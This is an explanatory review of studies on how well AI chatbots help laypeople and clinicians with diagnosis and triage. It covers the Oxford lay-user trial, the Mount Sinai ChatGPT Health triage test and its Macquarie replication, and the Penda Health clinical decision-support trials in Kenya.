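People in every group tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had. Some health services worry instead that cautious chatbots will send healthy people to hospital. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 did tend to choose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

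The accuracy figure counts all wrong answers equally, so it doesn't show how serious the mistakes were. If the doctors would have called an ambulance, a person who goes to the emergency department gets the same score as one who stays at home. Near misses like the first could account for part of the models' poor results.

### What happened in the conversations

The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. With so few conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could be between about 35% and 70%.

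One participant given the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although the scenario included all three details, which point towards gallstones. Other users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which are likely to get narrow answers. Another user held back information to check the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

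The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, once "pre-eclampsia" and once "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended part of a US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Some users coped well with such errors. One user with the kidney stone scenario noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

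Two people given the brain-bleed scenario each told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the second person said that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain, and GPT-4o may have responded to that.

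The advice to the first person was still dangerous. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be a sign of meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario. A doctor would probably have asked how the headache began, and the user could have answered because the scenario included that detail.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues checked whether two common tests, both cheaper than the trial, would have predicted its results. Developers could have run these tests before releasing the models to the public.

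The researchers first used MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. They tested the three models on 236 of its questions that mention conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the share of its users who named a relevant condition. In 26 of the 30, it was also higher than the share who chose the correct level of care. In several combinations, the exam score was above 80% while the user score was below 20%.

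Higher scores on the exam are expected because it offers a list of answers, whereas the trial's question about conditions did not. More importantly, the exam scores were largely unrelated to the users' results. MedQA therefore had little predictive validity in this setting, and a developer could not have used it to find the scenarios in which people would struggle. However, some scenarios had very few matching questions. Tinnitus had only 6, so a single question moved its score by 17 points, and noise of this size could hide a modest relationship.

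In the other test, GPT-4o played every patient in place of the human participants, using instructions the researchers adapted from the conversation experiment by Johri and colleagues. It received a scenario and the two questions, consulted one of the three chatbots and then answered. The researchers ran 300 conversations, ten for each combination of chatbot and scenario.

The simulated patients did better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right level of care in 57.3%. Their choices were also much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did, while real participants gave a mix of answers.

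A simulation that scored too high could still be useful if it showed which scenarios were hard. This one did so only weakly for the level of care. The slope relating real scores to simulated scores was 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only about 3 points higher on average. For naming conditions, all three slopes were close to zero or slightly negative. With only ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide, but these results do not justify using the simulation in place of people.

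Developers have since tried to make simulated users more realistic. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulator that generates practice conversations for training a medical model. Its simulated lay users follow patterns from 10,965 real conversations with chatbots and vary in how much they reveal in the first message. The remaining facts are kept in a private record, and the assistant is sometimes instructed to ask for them. This addresses the incomplete first messages in the Oxford trial.

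A realistic design does not show that a simulator predicts what people will do. *ProMed* (2025), which also trains medical models on simulated consultations, calls its simulated patients reliable because their replies were relevant and factually true to the case. A manual check of 50 samples confirmed this. But real patients wander off the point and get facts wrong, so a simulated patient could score perfectly on both measures and still be a poor copy of a person. Comparing the results of simulated and real conversations on the same cases, as Bean and colleagues did, is a better check.

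### How far the result can be trusted

Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024 and published in February 2026, and leading models have improved a great deal since the trial. They accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, and describe their results as a lower bound on performance. They consider it unclear whether people using the models would benefit from the improvement or whether the gap between benchmark and real-world performance would grow.

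More medical knowledge could hardly have helped with naming conditions, because the old models already succeeded about 95% of the time when given the full text. A newer model would have to help in other ways, such as by asking better questions or making its main suggestion harder to miss. But the models had plenty of room to improve at choosing the level of care, where they were right only 56.3% of the time on their own.

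A GP who worked on the trial replies more firmly in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models for triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and where) suggest the same problems remain. Those studies support this reply only if they involved real users, because the Oxford trial shows that a model's results on written cases can't establish how well people would do when using it.

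The participants also weren't ill. They read about symptoms such as a headache in a written scenario, and they couldn't answer a follow-up question if the scenario didn't contain the answer. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they recommend moving to more realistic tests once models do well in tests like this one. It is hard to tell which way this biased the results. Real patients know their own symptoms and care more about the outcome, but they may be frightened or in pain, and they don't have a page of text listing the relevant facts.

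People also don't normally consult a chatbot only once. For *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients to keep diaries of their chatbot use for four weeks. The patients returned to the chatbots throughout their care, for instance to prepare to talk to a doctor or to understand medical terms afterwards. A chatbot that fails to produce a diagnosis in one sitting might still be useful in these ways, which the Oxford trial wasn't designed to test.

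Low pay is another reason for doubt. Participants got £2.25 for two scenarios and several survey questions, so they may not have read the chatbot's replies carefully. This could explain some of the gap between how well the models performed alone and how well people performed using them. Low pay is a weaker explanation for why chatbot users did worse than the control group, because the control group was paid the same. It would explain that difference only if low effort hurt people's results more when they used a chatbot than when they searched the web, which is possible, but the trial gives no reason to assume it.

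The control group could search the web, so the trial compares chatbots with a fairly strong alternative. This is the right comparison for a UK health service, since anyone who can use a chatbot can also visit the NHS website. The result may not carry over to places without a trusted public source of medical information. It may also be out of date because web search has changed. Bean and colleagues note that AI summaries in search results were not yet common in 2024. A control group today would see many more of them, so a repeat of the trial would partly compare one kind of AI with another.

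The most important objection is that the 94.9% may be an unrealistic standard for any conversation, because the models got this score from a complete and well-organised text that patients are unlikely to type. The scoring may also have helped the models. It did not penalise wrong guesses, so a model that answers with a long list has an advantage over a person who writes down one or two conditions.

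Success fell from 94.9% to 60.7% with simulated patients, even though they had the whole scenario in front of them and cooperated fully. This 34-point drop is more than half of the 60-point gap. With real people, success fell by at least another 26 points. The split is approximate because the simulated patients predicted real behaviour poorly, but it suggests that much of the gap would remain even with an ideal user.

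Bean and colleagues reply that doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter. Doctors interview patients to find out, and Bean and colleagues argue that a chatbot for the public will need the same skill. This is a good reply if the aim is to judge whether a chatbot is ready for the public, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap anyone could close, because the trial had no group in which participants chatted with a doctor.

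### Later studies of people with symptoms

It is still uncertain whether people get more out of current models, partly because few researchers have measured what people do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, identified only 10 studies on symptom assessment and self-care. Most of the evidence in those studies was about people's views of chatbots and how they reported using them.

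A similar randomised study appeared a year before the Oxford trial, which The Star calls the first of its kind. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) had lay people judge what care a case needed before and after using either a language model or a symptom-assessment app. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with a good app, but barely changed with the language model, going from 54.8% to 54.2%. Both trials therefore found that language models did not help people choose the right care. The app may have done better because symptom apps usually take the user through a series of questions.

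A much larger Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), tested whether it helps for the chatbot to ask questions. The study recruited users of the Fitbit health app, and 13,917 of them completed a conversation with a chatbot about their own symptoms between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of the chatbot, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. Two worked through the standard questions that doctors learn to ask, such as when the symptoms began and what makes them worse. The last two chose their own questions.

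Each version produced a list of possible diagnoses. Two weeks later, the researchers asked participants who had not yet seen a clinician whether they had since received a diagnosis. For the 1,228 people who reported one, they counted the chatbot as correct if that diagnosis was among its top five. The four versions that asked questions were each more accurate than the one that let the user lead, by 27.6% on average. The versions with standard questions were right 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

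This is good evidence that some of the performance lost in conversation is avoidable, because the participants had real symptoms and the groups were designed to differ only in how the chatbot ran the interview. It also fits the Oxford transcripts, in which about half of the users' first messages were incomplete.

Breda and colleagues also asked doctors to make their own lists of diagnoses from a sample of 517 conversations. The chatbot's lists were more accurate than the doctors'. But the doctors had only transcripts of the chatbot's interviews, so the comparison leaves out their skill in questioning patients. The correct answers are also uncertain, since they depend on what participants remembered and reported, and fewer than one in ten participants reported a diagnosis.

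The Google study did not score what participants concluded after seeing the chatbot's list or where they went for care. In the Oxford trial, around half or more of the relevant suggestions made in the conversation were missing from the user's final answer, and a better interview might not reduce that loss. The Google study also had no group without a chatbot, and it used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not a current model.

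People seem to like chatbots that ask questions. In a randomised, blinded comparison in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), participants rated such a chatbot as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one, even though it sometimes took several turns to answer. These ratings suggest that users would accept being questioned before getting advice, but they don't show whether users understood the advice.

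None of these studies compares people using a leading 2026 model with people using no chatbot. In July 2025, Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China completed the one closest in design to the Oxford trial. Its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists 6,360 participants, nearly five times as many as at Oxford. The researchers assigned them to use either DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, or an ordinary search engine on written cases. They also planned to compare the results with those of the model alone and with doctors' decisions. The comparison with doctors is especially useful because the Oxford trial had no human standard for judging users' scores.

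## The ChatGPT Health triage test and the dispute over its format

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions from the public, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York began testing whether it could tell how urgently people needed care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed.

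In the Oxford trial, testing the models alone overstated how well chatbots worked when people used them. Critics of the Mount Sinai study argued that its strict multiple-choice format made ChatGPT Health look worse than it is. A replication gave the same cases to other models in four formats, and the under-triage rate ranged from 17% to 50%.

### Sixty cases and one prompt

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios covering 21 areas of medicine. They wrote each scenario twice, once with only symptoms and medical history and once with measurements such as blood tests and vital signs, which made 60 vignettes. Each vignette had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race (Black or White), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. They collected one response to each version, for a total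 of 960.

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care:

- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three doctors on the team independently used clinical guidelines to decide the right triage level for each vignette, and their answers agreed closely. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

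The prompt looked like a form that a patient had filled in, with headings for symptoms and history. ChatGPT Health had to use only the information in the message, explain its view in at most 150 words, choose a single letter and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

On the vignettes with one accepted triage level, ChatGPT Health was most accurate in the middle of the scale. It was right in 93.0% of responses when the correct level was B and 76.9% when it was C, but only 35.2% when it was A (stay at home) and 48.4% when it was D (emergency). It therefore also often recommended seeing a doctor when staying at home was enough. Whenever it under-triaged an emergency, it chose C.

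Playing down the symptoms affected only the vignettes with two accepted levels. In those, ChatGPT Health's answer differed from its answer to the plain version in 13.3% of responses when a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and in 3.3% when nobody had. The effect is clear, but its practical importance is doubtful, because only 21 of the 40 changed answers moved to a less urgent level and only 3 of the 480 responses to these vignettes fell below the range the doctors accepted. In the urgent and emergency cases with one accepted level, playing down the symptoms made no detectable difference.

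### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it built the product for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions, not to give a triage recommendation from a single prompt.

OpenAI has an interest in this argument, but the journal's referees had raised similar concerns before publication. One referee thought real patients would not write such prompts and suggested letting the model answer freely, then matching its answers to the four levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a forced choice made the results reproducible and left less room for subjective interpretation. They confirmed that they had not tried any other wording, and they added the forced choice to the paper's limitations.

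They defended the 52% as a probable lower bound on the error rate in real use. Their vignettes were complete and well organised, so they thought ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages people send. In their reply to another referee, they wrote more cautiously that only a direct test on such messages could establish the direction and size of the difference.

The lower-bound argument is weaker than it sounds. In real use, people leave out and misdescribe symptoms, which should make triage harder, but the chatbot can ask them questions, which could make it easier. OpenAI's objection is also inconclusive, since people in the Oxford trial could hold a conversation with the models and still did worse than the models alone. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal that they had no data on real use of ChatGPT Health, so nobody can yet say whether the test overstated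 or understated its performance, or by how much.

### Where the 52% comes from

Only 4 of the 60 vignettes had the emergency department as the sole correct answer. They described two patients, one having an asthma attack and the other with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids called ketones build up in the blood. Each patient appeared in one vignette with measurements and one without. ChatGPT Health responded to 16 versions of each vignette and under-triaged the patient in 33 of the 64 responses (51.6%).

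| Under-triaged responses | With measurements | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. A referee pointed out that the 16 versions of each case made the test look larger than it was, because the details that varied between them mostly had little effect on the answers. The 64 responses are closer to 16 repeats of four cases than to 64 different emergencies. They are good evidence that ChatGPT Health handled this asthma patient badly by the study's standard, but they can't establish a general error rate for emergencies.

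After the referee questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these cases in the main test would have lowered the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 out of 192). Neither figure is more correct than the other, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers included and in what proportions.

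Ramaswamy and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion from the contrast. They suggest that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. The data support this conclusion better, although two patients are too few to confirm it. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, made the same point in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

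Doctors could also disagree with the answer key. The asthma patient is 36, has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. The patient's blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised, which can mean that someone is tiring and no longer breathing deeply enough. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite asthma guidelines to justify treating this as impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health typically replied that the patient could still speak in full sentences, so the attack did not look immediately life-threatening but needed prompt attention.

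A doctor who later reviewed cases for the replication disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department (answer D). The case for D is weakest in the symptoms-only vignette, which omits the carbon dioxide reading but keeps the same correct answer. By comparison, the answer key accepts a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours for a patient with appendicitis.

### A replication that changed direction

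In March 2026, three researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney published a reply, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026). They tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 scenarios of their own. The models chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time with instructions like those in the Mount Sinai prompt, and 70.1% of the time when they received everyday messages and could reply freely.

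In an experiment that seemed to identify the cause of the failures, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the models a single asthma case 25 times with the four lettered options and 25 times without them. With the options, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time in free text. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. The researchers concluded that forced choice was the main source of failure and that natural wording restored the models' performance.

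This first version had two weaknesses. It tested 17 scenarios that language models had written under a doctor's direction, not the disputed cases. Its main comparison also changed several things at once, including the wording of the case, the instructions and the answer format.

For a revised version, the researchers gave the original 60 vignettes to six models. They used only the plain version of each, in which the patient is a White man, nobody plays down his symptoms and he has no difficulty getting care. They also rewrote every vignette as a message a patient might type. For example, the original diabetes vignette uses abbreviations for blood pressure and heart rate, while in the rewrite the patient says he has been "peeing a lot" and is worried about his results. A doctor checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had problems.

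The two wordings and two kinds of answer make four formats. In the first row of the table, the models received the Mount Sinai prompt word for word. In the second, the researchers deleted its instructions about the answer, its ban on outside information and its line about clarifying questions. The last two rows use the rewritten messages, one unchanged and one with an added request to reply with exactly one letter.

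| Wording of the case | Answer | Right level of care | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's message | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Everyday patient messages with free-text answers scored 3.1 points below the original prompt, the reverse of the March result. Asking for a letter instead of free text raised accuracy on these messages by 5.7 points. With the original wording, the answer format made little difference, with accuracy at 81.4% with a letter and 80.6% without one in a single run. Fraile Navarro and colleagues state that their general claim that natural wording improves triage does not hold, and they narrowed the paper's title and conclusions.

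The format affected accuracy on emergencies much more than overall accuracy. This is partly because only 4 of the 60 vignettes had D (go to the emergency department) as their only correct answer. Another 24 accepted either C (see a doctor within two days) or D, so choosing one over the other didn't change a model's score.

The emergency percentages are also based on very few responses. Six models answered each of the four vignettes twice, giving 48 answers per format, except in the format that the researchers ran only once, which has 24. With the original prompt, all eight errors were on the vignette of the asthma patient without measurements. Every model sent the diabetic patient to the emergency department every time, with or without his blood results. This suggests that the vignettes differ greatly in difficulty, which a single percentage does not show.

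### Scoring a reply that says "if"

When the models answered in free text, two other language models assigned each reply a letter. Their instructions were to score the main recommendation and ignore conditional advice.

For the diabetic patient without blood results, for example, the models typically replied that he might have ketoacidosis and advised him to check his blood sugar and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check them. The graders usually took "see someone today" as the main recommendation and scored the reply as C, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The correct answer was D, so the reply counted as under-triage.

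The scale has no option for care later the same day, so the graders had to label such advice as either less or more urgent than it was, and they sometimes disagreed. When the models answered the original wording in free text, one grader classed 1 of 6 replies about this patient as emergency advice and the other classed 5 of the same 6 that way. Across all the free-text emergency replies to the patients' messages, every label that counted as under-triage was a C.

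When the researchers added a request for one letter to the same message, the models chose D for this patient all 12 times. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say this is the same advice in another form, and argue that a rate that changes so much with the format is a property of the measurement. But the models wrote a new response in each format, and they may have chosen D because a single letter left no room for conditions. In that case, the format changed both the advice and its score. The researchers accept that their design can't separate the two explanations.

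A doctor on their team reviewed 24 of the free-text replies, a sample that deliberately included many difficult ones, and considered 20 of 23 safe. For the two sampled replies about the emergency patients without measurements, the doctor agreed with the graders that the advice amounted to C but disagreed with the answer key, thinking that C was appropriate. One doctor's opinion of a few replies can't overturn a key that three doctors agreed on, but it suggests that some of the "errors" are differences of medical opinion.

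The conditional advice might also lead different people to do different things. A diabetic who can't test his ketones should go straight to the emergency department if he follows the advice exactly, but someone who reads only the first half might book an appointment for the afternoon. A letter grade can't distinguish these cases, and neither study measured what a reader would do.

The researchers searched 720 free-text replies for keywords and found that 60% made more urgent care conditional on information the model didn't have, and 37% included at least one direct question to the patient. Every format ended after one reply, so the patient never answered. The graders therefore often scored the start of a conversation as if it were the model's final advice.

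### Looking for the format effect inside a model

In a companion study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which the format makes a difference. They used three small models whose internal workings researchers can inspect: two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. On the same 60 cases, they compared a lettered answer with free text while keeping the patient description identical.

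With patient-style wording, free text raised the smaller Gemma's accuracy by 16.7 points and lowered the larger one's by 10.0. Qwen's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers also tested the four recommendations in every possible order, which ruled out a simple preference for one position in the list.

The researchers examined the models' internal activity using sparse autoencoders, which break it into simpler patterns called features. The medical features they tracked responded to the patient's description in both formats. They also trained a simple classifier to tell from the models' internal activity whether a case might need emergency care. It ranked a random emergency case above a random non-emergency one at least 95% of the time, whichever format the model was about to answer in.

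The difference appeared at the last step before the model produced its answer letter. At that step, the medical features were inactive, the urgency of the case was harder to read, and most of the activity related to the multiple-choice instructions. This fits the idea that the models represented the urgency in both formats, but the format affected how they converted it into an answer.

The evidence is indirect because the researchers followed only three medical features in each layer they examined, and other features could have carried clinical information to the final step. They also labelled replies that put off the decision separately, but these explained little of the difference in accuracy in these small models, which are far weaker than the ones people use for health advice. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same analysis on ChatGPT Health.

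### What the two studies leave open

Neither study shows how often ChatGPT Health misjudges emergencies in actual use. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the product itself, but with one artificial prompt. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models through programming interfaces, using varied prompts but without whatever instructions and safeguards OpenAI adds to the product.

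Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a banner with a suicide helpline number appeared in only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. This result doesn't depend on the lettered options the way the triage score does. The replication could not check it, because this failure can only be seen in the product.

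The 52% for ChatGPT Health covers all 16 versions of each vignette, while the 16.7% for the six models on the identical prompt covers only the plain version, so the two figures are not directly comparable. On the same four plain prompts, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one emergency, or 25%, which is no real difference given that it answered each prompt only once. Across all 16 versions, however, it under-triaged the asthma patient with measurements 13 times, whereas the other models never did so in 12 attempts at the plain version. The cause could be the model behind the product, OpenAI's settings or the details that varied between versions.

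A small check in the March version suggests those details can matter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 versions of each of the two emergency vignettes without measurements. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it for the diabetic patient in all 8 versions without a remark playing down the symptoms, but in only 1 of the 8 versions that included such a remark. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no such effect on ChatGPT Health in clear-cut cases, so their result may not carry over to other models.

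Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the replication. In their answers to the journal's referees, they addressed the forced choice and the artificial wording, but not the later finding that emergency rates for the same cases differ between formats.

### Other triage tests in 2026

Chatbots can miss few emergencies even when a test gives them a single message and four lettered options. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used this format with 112 psychiatric vignettes in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, and the chatbots under-triaged only 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%). Of their 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended care that was too urgent, and the chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to overestimate urgency the most.

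The researchers then removed the four levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation that included when to seek care. The chatbots missed 3.8% of emergencies, so the format made little difference. This may be because one sentence with a time leaves a grader less to interpret than a long conditional reply. A language model graded the replies, and it agreed with two human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other.

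These results come from written psychiatric cases that GPT-5.4 generated and a psychiatrist checked, so they don't show that chatbots would handle asthma equally well. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a rival health assistant, and a third is a contractor there. The researchers also asked 50 clinicians to rate the cases, and two clinicians rating the same case chose the same triage level only 63.1% of the time on average. This is another reason not to treat every departure from an answer key as a mistake.

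Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a test that used the Mount Sinai benchmark on OpenEvidence, the medical AI whose maker advertised a perfect exam score. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, with a rate of 25% when the prompt gave only symptoms and zero when it included measurements. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% on the same benchmark, which suggests that the choice of product matters as well as the format.

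*Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (2026) tested how missing information affects the medical advice that models give. Auger and Scott simulated interviews between doctors and patients with headaches, and varied how many of 40 standard questions the doctor asked. Two OpenAI models then read the transcripts and recommended what the patient should do next. With complete interviews, GPT-5-mini gave unsafe advice in 9.3% of serious cases, such as meningitis or bleeding around the brain. When the doctor had asked only a fifth of the questions, the rate rose to 54.8%. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 7.0% to 42.9%.

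The 54.8% measures a more serious error than the similar Mount Sinai figure. Auger and Scott counted advice as unsafe only if it recommended routine follow-up or self-care, and they accepted advice to seek a review within 48 hours. By that definition, none of ChatGPT Health's 33 errors would count as unsafe.

Their experiment supports part of Ramaswamy and colleagues' lower-bound argument, because these models gave more dangerous advice when they had less information. As in the other triage tests, though, the models could only read a finished transcript and could not ask for missing details. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance. A model could then ask the diabetic patient for his ketone reading and use the answer in the advice that graders score.

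## AI assistance in working clinics

Nobody received treatment in the triage tests, but some clinicians now see patients while a language model checks their decisions, so researchers can measure AI's effect on real care. They can use process measures, which describe how well clinicians did their work, such as other doctors' ratings of their notes, and outcome measures, which record what happened to patients, such as whether they recovered.

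Measures of clinicians' errors and of patient outcomes can give different results, as they did for AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Doctors who reviewed the clinics' records found fewer errors when clinicians had the tool, but a randomised trial was inconclusive about whether fewer patients fared badly.

### Simulated patients and old records

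AI systems can score highly on diagnosis outside the clinic. Microsoft's MAI-DxO runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors that questions the patient, orders tests and debates the diagnosis. Unlike the models in the triage tests, it can ask for missing facts. Microsoft published its results in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of complex simulated cases.

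A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), gives a score of 36% for family doctors and general internists on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctors worked alone with reference materials, and the specialists who would normally treat such patients took no part. On a second set of cases, based on common visits to US emergency departments, Microsoft's MAI-DxO scored 80%. This was 1.7 times the doctors' accuracy, which implies that the doctors scored about 47%.

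Doctors did worse in Microsoft's first version of this comparison. In June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases, while the 21 doctors tested diagnosed 19.9%. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that those doctors could not consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Access to reference materials may explain much of the doctors' later improvement.

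Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston came closer to real care by testing an OpenAI model on the records of past emergency patients, which are messier than published cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a patient whose history of lupus led the model to correctly suggest inflammation of the heart. Across the experiments, the model matched and often outperformed doctors. However, doctors had already treated these patients, so the model's answers could not affect their care. Microsoft is planning a hospital study of MAI-DxO, but the system's results so far don't measure patient outcomes either.

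### Fewer errors in Penda's records

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. Each time an officer moves on from a key field in a patient's electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o. A green tick means the model flagged no concerns. A yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore, and a red pop-up marks a serious concern that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing. The officer still makes all decisions.

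*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), written by staff from Penda and OpenAI, reports the first large study of AI Consult. From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The reported total is 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16% fewer in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment and 10% fewer in choosing tests than those without it.

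These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Most of these errors apparently did not stop patients from recovering quickly. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, only 4.3% of those in the group without the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% in the group with it. That difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the call.

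The error ratings are uncertain too. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They saw only the written record, so they couldn't tell whether the officer had failed to ask a question or had asked it and not written down the answer. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it, so some of the improvement in history-taking may be fuller note-keeping.

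A change of prescription is harder to explain in this way. But the reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% when GPT-4.1 did the rating, compared with 12.7% when doctors did. Korom and colleagues suggest this could be because AI Consult also uses a language model to assess the notes, so clinicians may have adapted to what such models rate highly. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

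Patients' behaviour is also an imperfect measure. Those who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think this reflects whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed.

### A trial that measured treatment failure

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter outcome measure, treatment failure within 14 days of a visit. A treatment had failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family doctors judged the reported events. Neither the assistants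 nor the panel knew which patients' clinicians had used AI Consult.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers had randomly assigned the 103 clinical officers who treated them to work with or without the tool. Among the patients who remained after withdrawals and exclusions, treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 whose officers had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%).

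The main result was an odds ratio. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not, and the odds ratio divides the odds with the tool by the odds without it. From the raw counts:

odds ratio = (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) = 1.08

After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77).

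Agweyu and colleagues do not explain this reversal, but the mix of clinics probably contributed. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the tool group and 9% of the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the tool group and 13% of the control group. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman whoever provides it, for example because its patients are sicker, then the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

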